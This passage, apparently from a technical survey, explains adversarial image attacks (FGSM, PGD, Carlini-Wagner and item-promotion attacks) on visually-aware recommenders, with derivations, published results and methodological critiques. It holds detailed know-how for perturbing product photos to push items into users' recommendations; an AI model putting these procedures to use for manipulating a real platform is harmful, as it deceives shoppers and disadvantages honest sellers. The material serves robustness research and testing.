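$$\nabla_X\, s = J(X)^{T}\,\nabla_f\, s = J(X)^{T} w_u .$$

For ResNet-50, the extractor's matrix $J(X)$ has 2,048 rows and 150,528 columns, about 308 million entries, but the software never has to build it. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute gradients in training, computes $J(X)^\top w_u$ directly by passing $w_u$ backwards through the extractor layer by layer.

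One PGD step on a recommender then goes as follows.

1. Run the current photo through the extractor and compute the score.
2. Carry $w_u$ back through the extractor to get a gradient for every colour value.
3. Move each value by $\eta$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip to the budget and the valid range, and keep the photo if its score is the best so far.

Because $w_u$ is the same for every photo, the score is linear in the features. An attacker who could edit the stored features directly, within a Euclidean budget, could maximize this user's score with one step along $w_u$.

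The score is not linear in the pixels, because $J(X)$ depends on the photo. Many units in ResNet-50 output $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. While $z$ is negative, the unit outputs zero and contributes nothing to the gradient. A small change to the photo can make $z$ positive, and pixels that had no effect, or the opposite effect, may then start to raise the score. Repeated steps help because PGD recomputes $J(X)$ at every step, whereas FGSM computes it only once, at the original photo.

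Other recommenders differ only in the first part of the gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to the image features, or in the network behind the second part, $J(X)$. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs FGSM and PGD on the item photos of a VBPR recommender with a simplified score, $\gamma_u^{T}(\gamma_i + \mathbf{E}f_i)$. Its slope is $\mathbf{E}^{T}\gamma_u$, so code written for the full formula would compute the wrong direction. AlexRank scores an item by its distance from the user's earlier items, and its slope is $-2(f_i - \bar f)$, where $\bar f$ is the average feature vector of those items. This slope changes as the features move, so the first part also has to be recomputed at each step. In DVBPR the slope is $\theta_u$, but $J(X)$ belongs to a network that the platform trained itself.

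### A two-pixel example

Suppose a photo has two pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the score is

$$s(x_1,x_2) = 3x_1 - x_2 + 10\max(0,\ 2x_1 + x_2 - 1.55) .$$

This example is a miniature VBPR. The features are $x_1$, $x_2$ and the output of one $\max$ unit, and the weights $w_u$ are 3, −1 and 10. The photo starts at $(0.50, 0.50)$ and the budget allows each pixel to change by at most 0.10, so both must stay between 0.40 and 0.60. A rival item scores 3.0.

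At the start, $2x_1 + x_2$ is 1.50, so the $\max$ unit is off and the score is $1.5 - 0.5 = 1.0$. The gradient is $(3, -1)$, so FGSM brightens the first pixel and darkens the second by the full budget, reaching $(0.60, 0.40)$. The linear prediction there is 1.4, but the actual score is $1.8 - 0.4 + 10 \times 0.05 = 1.9$ because the unit turns on during the step. The item still scores well below its rival.

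PGD starts from the same point and takes steps of 0.04.

| Step | Gradient used | Pixels after clipping | Output of the unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | (0.50, 0.50) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (3, −1) | (0.54, 0.46) | 0 | 1.16 |
| 2 | (3, −1) | (0.58, 0.42) | 0.03 | 1.62 |
| 3 | (23, 9) | (0.60, 0.46) | 0.11 | 2.44 |
| 4 | (23, 9) | (0.60, 0.50) | 0.15 | 2.80 |
| 5 | (23, 9) | (0.60, 0.54) | 0.19 | 3.16 |
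| 6 | (23, 9) | (0.60, 0.58) | 0.23 | 3.52 |
| 7 | (23, 9) | (0.60, 0.60) | 0.25 | 3.70 |

The first two steps go in the same direction as FGSM. The second step turns the unit on, which changes the gradient to $(3 + 10 \times 2,\ -1 + 10 \times 1) = (23, 9)$. The second component is now positive, so PGD brightens the second pixel instead of darkening it. Projection first acts at step 3, where it cuts the first pixel from 0.62 to 0.60. It keeps returning that pixel to 0.60 until step 7, when it acts on both pixels.

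Under PGD, the score passes the rival's at step 5 and ends at 3.7. This is the highest score the budget allows, because both slopes are positive when the unit is on, making $(0.60, 0.60)$ the best corner, and the score can't exceed 1.4 when the unit is off.

A tester who stopped after four steps would have measured 2.80 and concluded that the rival was safe. A random start could also have helped, because the $\max$ unit is already on in 37.5% of the allowed square, and from any of those points the gradient immediately leads towards $(0.60, 0.60)$. Without that unit, the score would be linear in the pixels and both methods would finish at $(0.60, 0.40)$ with a score of 1.4.

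### Single-step and multi-step attacks on embeddings

Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020) compared the methods on recommenders in *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, an early version of their *MSAP* paper. They added the perturbation to the learned user and item vectors of a matrix factorization model trained with BPR, not to images, and tried to make its recommendations worse for all users.

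The two datasets were LastFM, which records the music listening of 2,847 people, and MovieLens 1M, which holds film ratings from 6,040 people. The measure was nDCG@10, which gives credit when an item the user chose appears in the top ten, and more credit the higher it appears. The nominal budget was 0.5, and the step size was 0.125.

On LastFM, FGSM reduced nDCG@10 from 0.2033 to 0.1216, while PGD reduced it to 0.0080 after 25 steps and 0.0051 after 50. From about 25 steps on, the recommender did roughly as badly as random recommendations. On the film data, FGSM reduced nDCG@10 from 0.0447 to 0.0368, while PGD reduced it to 0.0172, averaged over runs with different numbers of steps. BIM and PGD performed about equally, so PGD's random start made no clear difference.

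The formulas in this comparison don't limit the methods equally, although Anelli and colleagues describe it as having a fixed budget. FGSM rescales its perturbation to a Euclidean length of 0.5. The multi-step methods take steps of length 0.125 and clip each number in the perturbation separately to between −0.5 and 0.5. After 25 steps, their perturbation can therefore be as long as 3.1, about six times the length of FGSM's.

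They also found that the multi-step methods matched FGSM's damage with a budget of only about 0.1, which they present as a fivefold saving. At that budget each step has length 0.025, and 25 of them can add up to 0.625, slightly more than FGSM's 0.5. If the code follows the printed formulas, much of the advantage may come from the longer perturbation and not from recomputing the gradient. The study does show that these models break down under multi-step perturbations. It is weak evidence about how much PGD would gain over FGSM on photos, where both methods normally obey the same limit on each pixel. (Xian and colleagues later compared FGSM and PGD on stored image and text features.)

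### Signs that a run has failed

A badly run attack makes a recommender look safer than it is, and this mistake has been common in tests of classifiers. Croce and Hein combined Auto-PGD with two other attacks and re-tested more than 50 classifiers from papers that proposed defences. In all but two cases they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes automatic checks for six kinds of failure. Most of these checks can be used on recommenders with small changes.

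If the score doesn't move at all, the gradient is probably zero or missing. In a recommender, the simplest cause is that the code reads the item's features from a stored file instead of computing them from the image. A component with no useful derivative, such as rounding inside the loop, has the same effect. Pintor and colleagues get around such components by treating their derivative as 1 when computing the gradient.

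The objective can also cause the attack to fail. Croce and Hein show that when a network is very confident, the usual classification loss becomes so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. A raw VBPR score can't flatten this way, but the BPR loss can if an attacker tries to raise it for a pair of items that the model already ranks with a wide margin.

A score that jumps up and down suggests that the step is too large or the gradient is noisy. If the step is too large, the tester can halve it and restart from the best photo. Noise often comes from randomness in the model. To detect it, Pintor and colleagues evaluate the loss at 100 random points very close to the input and flag an average relative change of 10% or more. A recommender's score has no natural zero, so a tester should compare the change with the gap to the $K$-th rival instead. If the model is random by design, averaging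 the gradient over several evaluations helps.

If the score is still rising at the end, the run was too short. Pintor and colleagues track the best value so far and call a run unfinished if the last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. Restarts need a similar check. If the twentieth random start still finds a clearly better photo than the first nineteen, there are probably better ones to find.

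Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image of a run even when an earlier one had worked, so a successful result could be lost. A tester should store the best image from the run, judged by rank if rank is the measure of success.

A score gain in the attack code can also disappear when the recommender scores the saved file. Rounding can cause this, and so can a processing step that the attack code leaves out. In one case, researchers attacked a classifier protected by JPEG compression but removed the compression from the copy they used to compute gradients. Comparing the attack code's score with the recommender's score for the saved file reveals both problems.

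When none of this explains a failure, Pintor and colleagues remove the perturbation budget. An unlimited attack on a classifier should always succeed, since it may turn the photo into a picture of anything. On a recommender it may still fail, because the other terms in an item's score may keep the item out of the list whatever its photo looks like. But the unlimited attack could in principle reproduce any photo in the catalogue, so the tester can give the item each of those photos in turn and note the highest score. If PGD without a budget can't at least match that score, the optimization has got stuck, and its failure within the budget is weak evidence that the recommender is robust.

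## Changing the category an image is read as

The first adaptation of PGD to recommender images kept the classification loss instead of optimizing a recommendation score. It made the extractor's classifier mislabel a product, which was meant to change how the recommender treated that product. *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023) calls such attacks "classifier-targeted" and attacks on the ranking itself "ranker-targeted".

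The recommender and the classifier use the same feature vector. If a shop recommends running shoes often and socks rarely, socks whose photo is misclassified as a running shoe may therefore be recommended more often.

### Socks as running shoes

Di Noia and colleagues introduced this attack as TAaMR and tested it on two fashion datasets. The code that Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020) published for *Targeted Adversarial Attack against Multimedia Recommender Systems (TAaMR)* goes through these steps:

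1. Classify every product photo and store its feature vector.
2. Generate recommendations from the clean photos and count how often each category appears.
3. Choose a rarely recommended source category and a popular target category.
4. Run FGSM or PGD on the source photos, aiming for the target label.
5. Extract the features again, generate new recommendations and compare the counts.
6. Compute image-quality measures on the altered photos.

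Step 4 needs a targeted loss. Let $p_c(X)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to category $c$ for photo $X$, and let $t$ be the target category. The usual loss is $L_t(X) = -\ln p_t(X)$, which is small when the classifier is confident that the photo shows the target. The attacker wants to lower it, so the sign of the PGD step is reversed:

$$X^{k+1} = \Pi_S\big(X^{k} - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X L_t(X^{k}))\big) .$$

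The last layer of a ResNet-50 computes a raw score $z_c = v_c^{T}f + b_c$ for each category from the feature vector $f$, where $v_c$ and $b_c$ are learned weights. The gradient of $\ln p_t$ with respect to the features is therefore $v_t - \sum_c p_c v_c$, which is backpropagated to the pixels through the extractor's matrix $J(X)$. An attack on one user's VBPR score would backpropagate $w_u$ instead. The two directions may well overlap, because VBPR learns from users who buy running shoes to give higher scores to the features those shoes share. But the classification loss does not ensure this overlap, and $w_u$ differs from user to user.

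The attacks targeted VBPR and AMR. *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2018) introduced AMR, which uses VBPR's scoring formula but trains against perturbed image features. Anelli and colleagues describe the outcome as partial protection, because altered photos could still disturb the recommendations of both models. They then ran a larger study to test whether a more robust feature extractor would help.

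### The 54 combinations

In the follow-up study, Anelli and colleagues combined three recommenders, three versions of the extractor and six sets of photos (one clean and five attacked), and ran all 54 combinations on each of three datasets. The recommenders were VBPR, AMR and a factorization machine (FM), a general-purpose model that accepts item attributes as extra inputs. One version of the extractor was the normal ResNet-50, and the other two had been trained on attacked photos, a method called adversarial training.

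For each dataset, the experiment used one source category and one target category that the recommenders suggested about four times as often. The last two columns give the average number of products from these categories in a clean top-50 list.

| Dataset | Users | Products | Source → target | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men | 24,379 | 7,371 | sandal → running shoe | 1.03 | 4.79 |
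| Amazon Women | 16,668 | 2,981 | jersey or T-shirt → brassiere or bandeau | 1.26 | 4.27 |
| Tradesy | 6,253 | 1,670 | suit → trench coat | 0.90 | 3.70 |

Anelli and colleagues filtered out the products with the fewest recorded interactions, so the average product had between 12 and 18. The results therefore apply to established products, not cold items.

FGSM and PGD each ran with budgets $\epsilon$ of 4 and 8 brightness levels. PGD started from random noise and took 10 steps of $\epsilon/6$. The steps add up to about $1.7\epsilon$, slightly less than the $2\epsilon$ that a random start can require.

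The fifth attack was the Euclidean version of Carlini and Wagner's method. It has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that produces the target label, by minimizing

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + a\,\max\Big(\max_{c\neq t} z_c - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big) .$$

The second term penalizes any category that scores above the target. The constant $a$ sets the weight of this penalty, and $\kappa$ is the margin by which the target must outscore every other category. Anelli and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0, so once the target had the highest score, raising it further did not reduce the penalty. The attack ran for up to 1,000 iterations, with a five-step search for $a$. They saved all attacked photos without lossy compression.

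Because they retrained the recommender after each attack, every comparison below is between two separately trained models.

### Counting sandals

The study's main measure is the category hit ratio, CHR@K. Let $I_c$ be the set of products in the source category. For one user,

$$\mathrm{CHR}_u@K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{chit}(u,k) ,$$

where $\mathrm{chit}(u,k)$ is 1 if the product in place $k$ of the user's list belongs to $I_c$, and 0 otherwise. The published figure is the average over users. The classifier's labels define $I_c$, so a tester has to fix the set before the attack. Otherwise every successfully altered sandal would drop out of the count.

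By this formula CHR can't exceed 1, yet many of the published values do, and one is above 5. The values make sense as the average number of source products per list, without the division by $K$. Merra reads them this way, taking a value of 1.3126 to mean at least one suit in each top-20 list. (An average of 1.3 doesn't guarantee that, since some lists may hold several suits and others none.)

The published values also support this reading. For FM on clean Amazon Men photos, the value is 0.4857 at $K=20$ and 1.1959 at $K=50$, about 2.5 times as high for a list 2.5 times as long. A share or percentage of the list would have stayed about the same. Dividing the published CHR@20 by 20 gives the value that the formula defines.

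Feature loss measures how far an attack moves the feature vector. It is the mean squared change per feature,

$$\mathrm{FL} = \frac{1}{F}\lVert f' - f\rVert^2 ,$$

where $f$ and $f'$ are the vectors before and after the attack and $F$ is 2,048. The published table gives feature loss in thousandths, although its caption attaches the scaling to the success rate instead. The values here are in original units.

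### Fooling the classifier without promoting the product

These are the results for VBPR on Amazon Men with the normal extractor. Success is the share of altered photos that fooled the classifier.

| Attack | Success | Feature loss | CHR@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.6352 |
| FGSM, budget 4 | 65% | 0.014 | 0.5665 |
| FGSM, budget 8 | 87% | 0.036 | 0.6052 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 89% | 0.021 | 0.5972 |
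| PGD, budget 4 | 97% | 0.037 | 1.0936 |
| PGD, budget 8 | 100% | 0.135 | 1.5736 |

With the larger budget, PGD raised the sandals' share of the top 20 places from 3.2% to 7.9%. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the classifier on 89% of the photos but did not raise the sandals' share. The drop to 0.5972 is small enough that retraining alone could have caused it.

A photo's label changes as soon as another category's score passes the current one's, so a photo near the boundary needs only a small change. A recommender doesn't use this boundary and instead computes a score from the photo's features. Suppose an extractor has just two features, and the classifier labels a photo a sandal if the first is larger and a running shoe if the second is. A sandal's photo starts at $(3, 2)$. For a user with weights $(0.2, 1)$, it contributes $0.6 + 2 = 2.6$ to the item's score, and the contribution must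 reach 4 for the item to enter her list. An attack that stops just past the boundary, at $(2.5, 2.51)$, changes the label but raises the contribution only to 3.01. An attack that continues to $(1, 5)$ produces the same label but raises the contribution to 5.2, which is enough to put the item on her list.

PGD tends to keep changing an image even when the classifier is already confident, because the sign function gives every step its full size. Anelli and colleagues describe their PGD as stopping at the first success, but their results suggest that many runs continued. On Tradesy, a budget of 4 fooled the classifier on every photo, yet doubling the budget still raised feature loss from 0.053 to 0.176. Larger steps and a larger random start could explain part of that increase, but probably not all of it. Anyone repeating the study should check whether the code stops early, because a run that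 does may change the label without promoting the item.

Anelli and colleagues conclude that promotion depends more on the size of the feature change than on the success rate. Their VBPR results mostly support this. In 28 of the 30 pairs of attacks (ten per dataset), the attack with the higher feature loss also had the higher CHR@20. The attack with the higher success rate had the higher CHR@20 in 23 pairs, and three other pairs were tied on success rate. On Tradesy, for example, Carlini and Wagner's attack and both versions of PGD reached 100% success, but their CHR@20 ranged from 0.45 to 1.70.

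Still, feature loss leaves out direction. In the table above, FGSM with a budget of 8 and PGD with a budget of 4 moved the features by almost the same amount, and only PGD promoted the sandals. For a fixed VBPR model, the change in a user's score is $w_u^{T}(f'-f)$, and

$$\big|w_u^{T}(f'-f)\big| \le \lVert w_u\rVert \sqrt{F\cdot\mathrm{FL}} .$$

Feature loss therefore limits how much the score can change, but not whether it rises or falls. A low feature loss is good evidence that an attack on a fixed model will have little effect, while a high one means only that the effect could be large. The evidence from a low loss is weaker if the model is retrained, since retraining also changes $w_u$ and the rest of the model.

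AMR on Amazon Women is a clear exception to the pattern. In Merra's slightly recalculated figures, with budgets of 4 for FGSM and PGD, all three attacks raised CHR@20 from 0.99 to between 1.27 and 1.42. The gain was largest for FGSM, which had the lowest feature loss, and smallest for PGD, which had the highest.

The attacked products also moved up within the lists. Anelli and colleagues measured this with a second score, nCDCG, which gives a product in place $k$ a weight of $1/\log_2(1+k)$, so first place counts about four times as much as twentieth. For VBPR on Amazon Men, PGD with a budget of 8 raised nCDCG@20 by a factor of 2.7, compared with 2.5 for CHR@20. Recall, the share of users whose held-out purchase appears in their top 20, only went from 0.0127 to 0.0126, so a shop that monitored only overall accuracy would have missed the attack.

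### Other recommenders

AMR was no safer than VBPR. On Amazon Men, PGD with a budget of 8 raised AMR's CHR@20 from 0.3876 to 2.1264, more than five times the clean value and a larger jump than VBPR's. Merra attributes this to AMR being trained against changes to stored features, while these attacks change pixels.

None of the attacks changed FM's results much. Under the most effective attack, Anelli and colleagues measured an average change in CHR@20 of 8.66% for FM, compared with 127% for VBPR. They suggest that the software they used for FM isn't designed for 2,048 continuous image features. A simpler explanation may be that FM was recommending products more or less at random, since its recall on clean Amazon Men photos was 0.0027, which is what 20 random picks from 7,371 products would achieve. Altering a photo can't mislead such a model, so FM's stability isn't evidence of robustness.

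Merra's thesis extends the study to 156 combinations by adding two models, one of which is Attentive Collaborative Filtering (ACF). With the normal extractor, ACF's CHR@20 changed by only 0.79% on average. Merra attributes this to ACF's more detailed image representation and its use of the user's earlier items. The scoring formula in the thesis mainly supports the second reason. ACF computes the score as $(p_u + v_u)^{T}q_i$, where $p_u$ and $q_i$ are ordinary learned vectors and $v_u$ summarizes the items the user already has. The formula doesn't include the candidate item's photo, so altering a sandal's photo can't directly raise the sandal's score for a new buyer, though it can affect the lists of people who own that sandal and can influence training.

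The other addition is DVBPR, which trains its own extractor. The attacker had no access to that network and reused photos made to fool ResNet-50. CHR@20 rose in three of nine tests and fell in six. The largest gain was on Amazon Women, where Carlini and Wagner's attack raised it from 0.78 to 0.90. Merra concludes that transferred attacks can fool DVBPR, but the results are weak evidence of a dependable effect because they are mixed and each test used one retrained model.

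### How visible the changes were

Merra measured visibility with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares a neural network's internal activations for two images and weights the differences using human judgements. Identical images get 0, and higher values mean a more noticeable change. The values below are for the normal extractor.

| Attack | Amazon Men | Amazon Women |
|---|---|---|
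| FGSM, budget 8 | 0.017 | 0.029 |
| PGD, budget 8 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.002 | 0.003 |

PGD was less visible than FGSM at the same budget and promoted the products far more. FGSM changes almost every colour value by the full budget, while PGD can change many of them by less. Carlini and Wagner's attack was the hardest to see, as expected, because it minimizes the change. Merra calls the artifacts barely perceptible based on a measure of visibility, not a test with shoppers.

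### Extractors trained to resist the attack

The two hardened extractors in *Assessing Perceptual and Recommendation Mutation of Adversarially-Poisoned Visual Recommenders* (Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020) were ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with attacked photos. One was trained on photos attacked with PGD at a budget of 4. The other was trained with FGSM at the same budget, using free adversarial training, which is 3 to 30 times faster because it updates the network and the perturbation in the same backward pass.

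Both adversarially trained models were much harder to fool as classifiers. On Amazon Men, the success rate of PGD with a budget of 8 fell from 100% to 24% with standard adversarial training and 21% with the free version. Feature loss fell to less than a four-hundredth of its former value. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded most often against these models, with rates of 48% and 42%.

The recommendation results look much less reassuring. The table gives VBPR's CHR@20 for each extractor, with its own clean value as the baseline.

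| Dataset | Extractor | Clean | PGD, budget 8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men | normal | 0.635 | 1.574 | 2.5 |
| | adversarial training | 0.303 | 0.625 | 2.1 |
| | free adversarial training | 0.370 | 0.614 | 1.7 |
| Amazon Women | normal | 0.438 | 1.446 | 3.3 |
| | adversarial training | 0.511 | 0.641 | 1.3 |
| | free adversarial training | 0.342 | 0.614 | 1.8 |
| Tradesy | normal | 0.411 | 1.698 | 4.1 |
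| | adversarial training | 0.297 | 0.473 | 1.6 |
| | free adversarial training | 0.311 | 0.532 | 1.7 |

Each extractor needs its own baseline because the clean recommendations differ between extractors. The products that count as sandals may also differ, since each extractor's labels define the category.

With a hardened extractor, the attacked products' numbers stayed below the levels they reached with the normal extractor, but they still rose in every case tested. Carlini and Wagner's attack did slightly better than PGD on Amazon Men, with 0.665 against 0.644. Anelli and colleagues conclude that hardening the extractor protects the classifier but doesn't guarantee protection for the recommender.

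Several of the figures are hard to explain as effects of the attacks. On Amazon Women with free adversarial training, FGSM with a budget of 4 had a success rate of 0% and moved the average feature vector by only about 0.14, yet CHR@20 rose by 78%. With the normal extractor, PGD produced a much larger gain, but it moved the vector by about 16. The strength of the attack also made little difference on Amazon Men with standard adversarial training, where all five attacks gave a CHR@20 between 0.59 and 0.67 even though their feature losses differed by a factor of 85.

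The accuracy figures for Amazon Men show the same problem. VBPR's recall on clean photos was 0.0127 with the normal extractor, 0.0193 with standard adversarial training and 0.0236 with free adversarial training. After PGD or Carlini and Wagner's attack, recall with either adversarially trained extractor fell to between 0.0123 and 0.0129, about the same as with the normal extractor on clean photos. Slightly altering photos of sandals shouldn't cut a recommender's accuracy across the whole catalogue by a third to a half. AMR with standard adversarial training also recommended only 224 different products in its clean run, but over 1,400 in its attacked runs.

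So the clean and attacked runs probably differed in something besides the sandal photos. This pattern could arise, for example, if the attacked runs took the features of all the unaltered products from the normal extractor. Differences between training runs may also have contributed. Merra marks many of the changes as statistically significant, but a test that compares users' lists from two trained models can't separate the effect of an attack from chance variation in training.

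The AMR results depend heavily on the clean baselines. On Amazon Men, PGD with a budget of 8 lowered CHR@20 from 0.49 to 0.43 with standard adversarial training and raised it from 0.11 to 0.39 with free adversarial training. The attacked values are close, so most of the difference comes from the clean runs. Merra cites a similar rise from the same low baseline as evidence that hardening both the extractor and the recommender fails.

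The length of the recommendation list can also reverse a result. On Amazon Women, with AMR and standard adversarial training, Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the number of source products in the top 20 compared with the clean run, but increased the number in the top 100 by about 22%.

A tester can check for a faulty baseline by running the entire attack procedure, including saving the photos, extracting the features and retraining, with a budget of zero. The photos are then unchanged, so CHR should match the clean value over several repetitions. If it rises anyway, the cause is the procedure, not the perturbation.

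## Raising an item's ranking score directly

An attack can optimize the recommendation score directly instead of targeting a class label. Cohen and colleagues do this for one user at a time, but a seller with a new product usually wants a single photo that works on thousands of users. Liu and Larson designed three attacks for this purpose, which they call adversarial item promotion. The insider attack uses the platform's user vectors, the expert attack uses only the feature extractor, and the semantic attack uses no model.

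### The insider attack

The insider looks for one change $\delta$ that raises the item's total score over the set $U$ of all users. Liu and Larson give a separate objective for each recommender. In these objectives, $\phi$ is a pre-trained extractor, $\Phi$ is the network that DVBPR trains for itself, and $f_j$ is the feature vector of an item the user already has.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{AlexRank:}\quad & \max_\delta \sum_{u\in U} -\frac{1}{|I_u^{+}|}\sum_{j\in I_u^{+}} \lVert \phi(X_i+\delta) - f_j\rVert^2 \\
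\text{VBPR:}\quad & \max_\delta \sum_{u\in U} \theta_u^{T}\mathbf{E}\,\phi(X_i+\delta) \\
\text{DVBPR:}\quad & \max_\delta \sum_{u\in U} \exp\big(\theta_u^{T}\Phi(X_i+\delta)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The VBPR sum equals $|U|\,\bar\theta^{T}\mathbf{E}\,\phi(X_i+\delta)$, where $\bar\theta$ is the average of the user vectors. The attack therefore promotes the item to a hypothetical user whose vector is $\bar\theta$, and an insider who knew $\bar\theta$ but not the individual user vectors could run it just as well.

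The AlexRank sum simplifies similarly, to $-|U|\,\lVert\phi(X_i+\delta) - m\rVert^2$ plus a constant. The point $m$ comes from averaging the features of each user's items, then averaging the results over users. The insider moves the photo's features towards this single point.

The exponential prevents this simplification for DVBPR. It weights each user's gradient by $\exp(\theta_u^{T}\Phi)$, so a user whose score is 3 points higher counts about 20 times as much. The users with the highest scores for the item therefore influence the attack most, even if the item is already in their lists.

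### Imitating a popular product

The expert attack replaces the users with a hook item, a product that sells well on the platform. It changes the photo so that its features move towards those of the hook's photo:

$$\min_\delta \lVert \phi(X_i+\delta) - \phi(X_{\text{hook}})\rVert_2 .$$

The attacker can compute everything in this formula from the extractor and two photos. Liu and Larson took the mechanism from earlier work on imitating an image's features and added the use of a popular product as the target.

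Copying the hook item's image features reproduces only part of what puts it in users' recommendation lists. In VBPR, a popular product also has its own bias and item vector, which the model learned from its purchases, and a new item with the same image features gets neither.

For the semantic attack, Liu and Larson shrink the hook's photo, paste it visibly beside the product and add a caption such as "match your jeans". A seller could also photograph a model wearing both products, but Liu and Larson did not test this version on the full set of items because each photo takes too long to make. The attack uses no gradient and has no perturbation budget. The picture stays sharp and shows the product for sale, so the attack looks much like ordinary advertising.

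### What the clipping limits

The insider and expert attacks use Adam, an optimizer that sets the step for each colour value from running averages of its past gradients, while standard PGD moves every value by the same amount. Liu and Larson set the budget $\epsilon$ to 32 brightness levels, four times the largest budget Anelli and colleagues used in their category attacks.

They describe this budget as a limit on the whole perturbation, but their printed algorithm does something else. Each pass goes as follows.

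1. Find a change $\delta$ that improves the objective at the current image.
2. Clip every entry of $\delta$ to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
3. Add $\delta$ to the current image.
4. Add $\delta$ again, and clip the result to the valid brightness range.

After the last pass, the algorithm rounds the image to whole brightness levels. It never compares the image with the original photo, so the clipping limits the change in each pass but not the total change. Each pass adds $\delta$ twice, so it can move a pixel by 64 levels, and four passes could turn black into white. The same steps appear in the reprint by Liu (2025), in *Perspectives on Adversarial Machine Learning in Intelligent Information Systems*.

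The results suggest that the experiments limited the total change to a photo. The expert attack ran for 5,000 iterations with a learning rate of 0.01 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. If clipping had limited only the change in each iteration, a budget of 4 levels would have been enough to change the photo completely, and larger budgets would have had little further effect. But larger budgets made a large difference on DVBPR. This evidence is indirect because the 5,000 iterations might all take place within step 1.

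In the released code, the line to look for is one that clips the difference between the current image and the original:

$$X^{k} \leftarrow X + \mathrm{clip}(X^{k}-X,\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon) .$$

A tester can also check the output by subtracting the original photo from the saved one. No colour value should differ by more than 32.

### How well the attacks worked

Liu and Larson used data from 34,244 users of Amazon Men and 33,864 users of Tradesy. They tested 1,000 cold items in each dataset. For each cold item, the recommender ranked 1,002 items per user: the cold item, BPR's 1,000 candidates, and the item held out as that user's test purchase.

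The hooks were the items with the most interactions in the training data: a pair of Levi's 501 jeans on Amazon Men and a gray coat on Tradesy. The insider attack made 10 passes (epochs) through the users and took about two hours on one graphics card to alter 1,000 photos.

The table gives HR@5, with the prediction shift in brackets. Prediction shift is the average change in score over all users and attacked items. It can only be compared within a row, because each recommender has its own score scale on each dataset.

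| Dataset and recommender | Original photo | Insider | Expert | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men, AlexRank | 0.0011 | 0.8296 (+16.13) | 0.0036 (+15.94) | 0.0017 (+11.1) |
| Amazon Men, VBPR | 0.0017 | 0.2678 (+3.27) | 0.0150 (+3.16) | 0.0027 (+0.88) |
| Amazon Men, DVBPR | 0.0010 | 0.7211 (+13.54) | 0.0646 (+4.80) | 0.0181 (+4.82) |
| Tradesy, AlexRank | 0.0003 | 0.9399 (+26.89) | 0.0002 (−0.67) | 0.0000 (−3.44) |
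| Tradesy, VBPR | 0.0022 | 0.0783 (−0.79) | 0.0048 (+1.60) | 0.0048 (+1.45) |
| Tradesy, DVBPR | 0.0011 | 0.2711 (+3.64) | 0.0384 (+1.89) | 0.0005 (+1.19) |

An item placed at random in the ranking would have a hit ratio of 5/1,002, or about 0.005. With their original photos, the cold items scored below this in every case, probably because BPR had selected the competing items to suit each user. The insider attack beat random placement in all six tests, the expert attack in three and the semantic attack in one.

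Liu and Larson summarize the insider attack as a rise from 35 users with the item in their top five to over 20,000, averaged over the three recommenders. The Amazon Men figures in the table average about 43 users before the attack and 20,760 after it, and the Tradesy figures average about 41 and 14,550. The results vary widely between recommenders. With VBPR, the attack reached about 9,200 users on Amazon Men and 2,700 on Tradesy.

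The expert attack's two best results are both on DVBPR, where the paper's formula implies that the attacker had the platform's own network. On AlexRank and VBPR, where a public extractor is enough, the attack's best result was 0.0150, or about 510 users.

The semantic attack raised the hit ratio in four of the six tests. Its one large gain, on DVBPR with Amazon Men, put the item into the top five recommendations for about 580 more users. That is a lot for an attack that needs only a photo editor. On Tradesy, however, the same recommender ranked the item slightly lower than before the attack.

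The insider attack also displaced other products. On Amazon Men, it cut the hit ratio of users' held-out purchases from 0.0187 to 0.0140 with AlexRank, but only from 0.0191 to 0.0190 with VBPR. These figures are for promoting one item at a time, and Liu and Larson note that promoting several at once could do more harm.

### Weak hooks

The expert and semantic attacks did poorly with AlexRank on Tradesy, where they lowered the average score and the hit ratio. Liu and Larson attribute the weaker results on Tradesy to the hook, a gray coat that had the most interactions in the training data but whose own HR@5 was rather low.

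A popular product can be a poor hook even when its photo is easy to imitate, because AlexRank ignores popularity and VBPR uses it only through terms that the attacker can't copy. A tester with an offline copy of the recommender can measure a hook's strength by giving the cold item the hook's exact photo and recording its rank. This is the rank a perfect imitation would achieve, so it helps the tester tell whether an attack failed because of a bad hook or a failed optimization. Liu and Larson used only one hook per dataset, so testing several would show how much the result depends on the choice of hook.

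### Comparison with changing the category

Liu and Larson also ran Di Noia and colleagues' category attack on the same cold items. They used FGSM and a 20-step PGD to make AlexNet classify the photos as the most popular category, which was T-shirts on Amazon Men and suits on Tradesy. The table compares the changes in HR@5 from the category attack and the expert attack.

| Dataset and recommender | Expert | Category, FGSM | Category, PGD |
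|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men, AlexRank | +0.0025 | −0.0010 | +0.0100 |
| Amazon Men, VBPR | +0.0133 | +0.0014 | −0.0011 |
| Amazon Men, DVBPR | +0.0636 | +0.0070 | −0.0005 |
| Tradesy, AlexRank | −0.0001 | −0.0002 | +0.0019 |
| Tradesy, VBPR | +0.0026 | +0.0183 | −0.0014 |
| Tradesy, DVBPR | +0.0373 | −0.0008 | −0.0004 |

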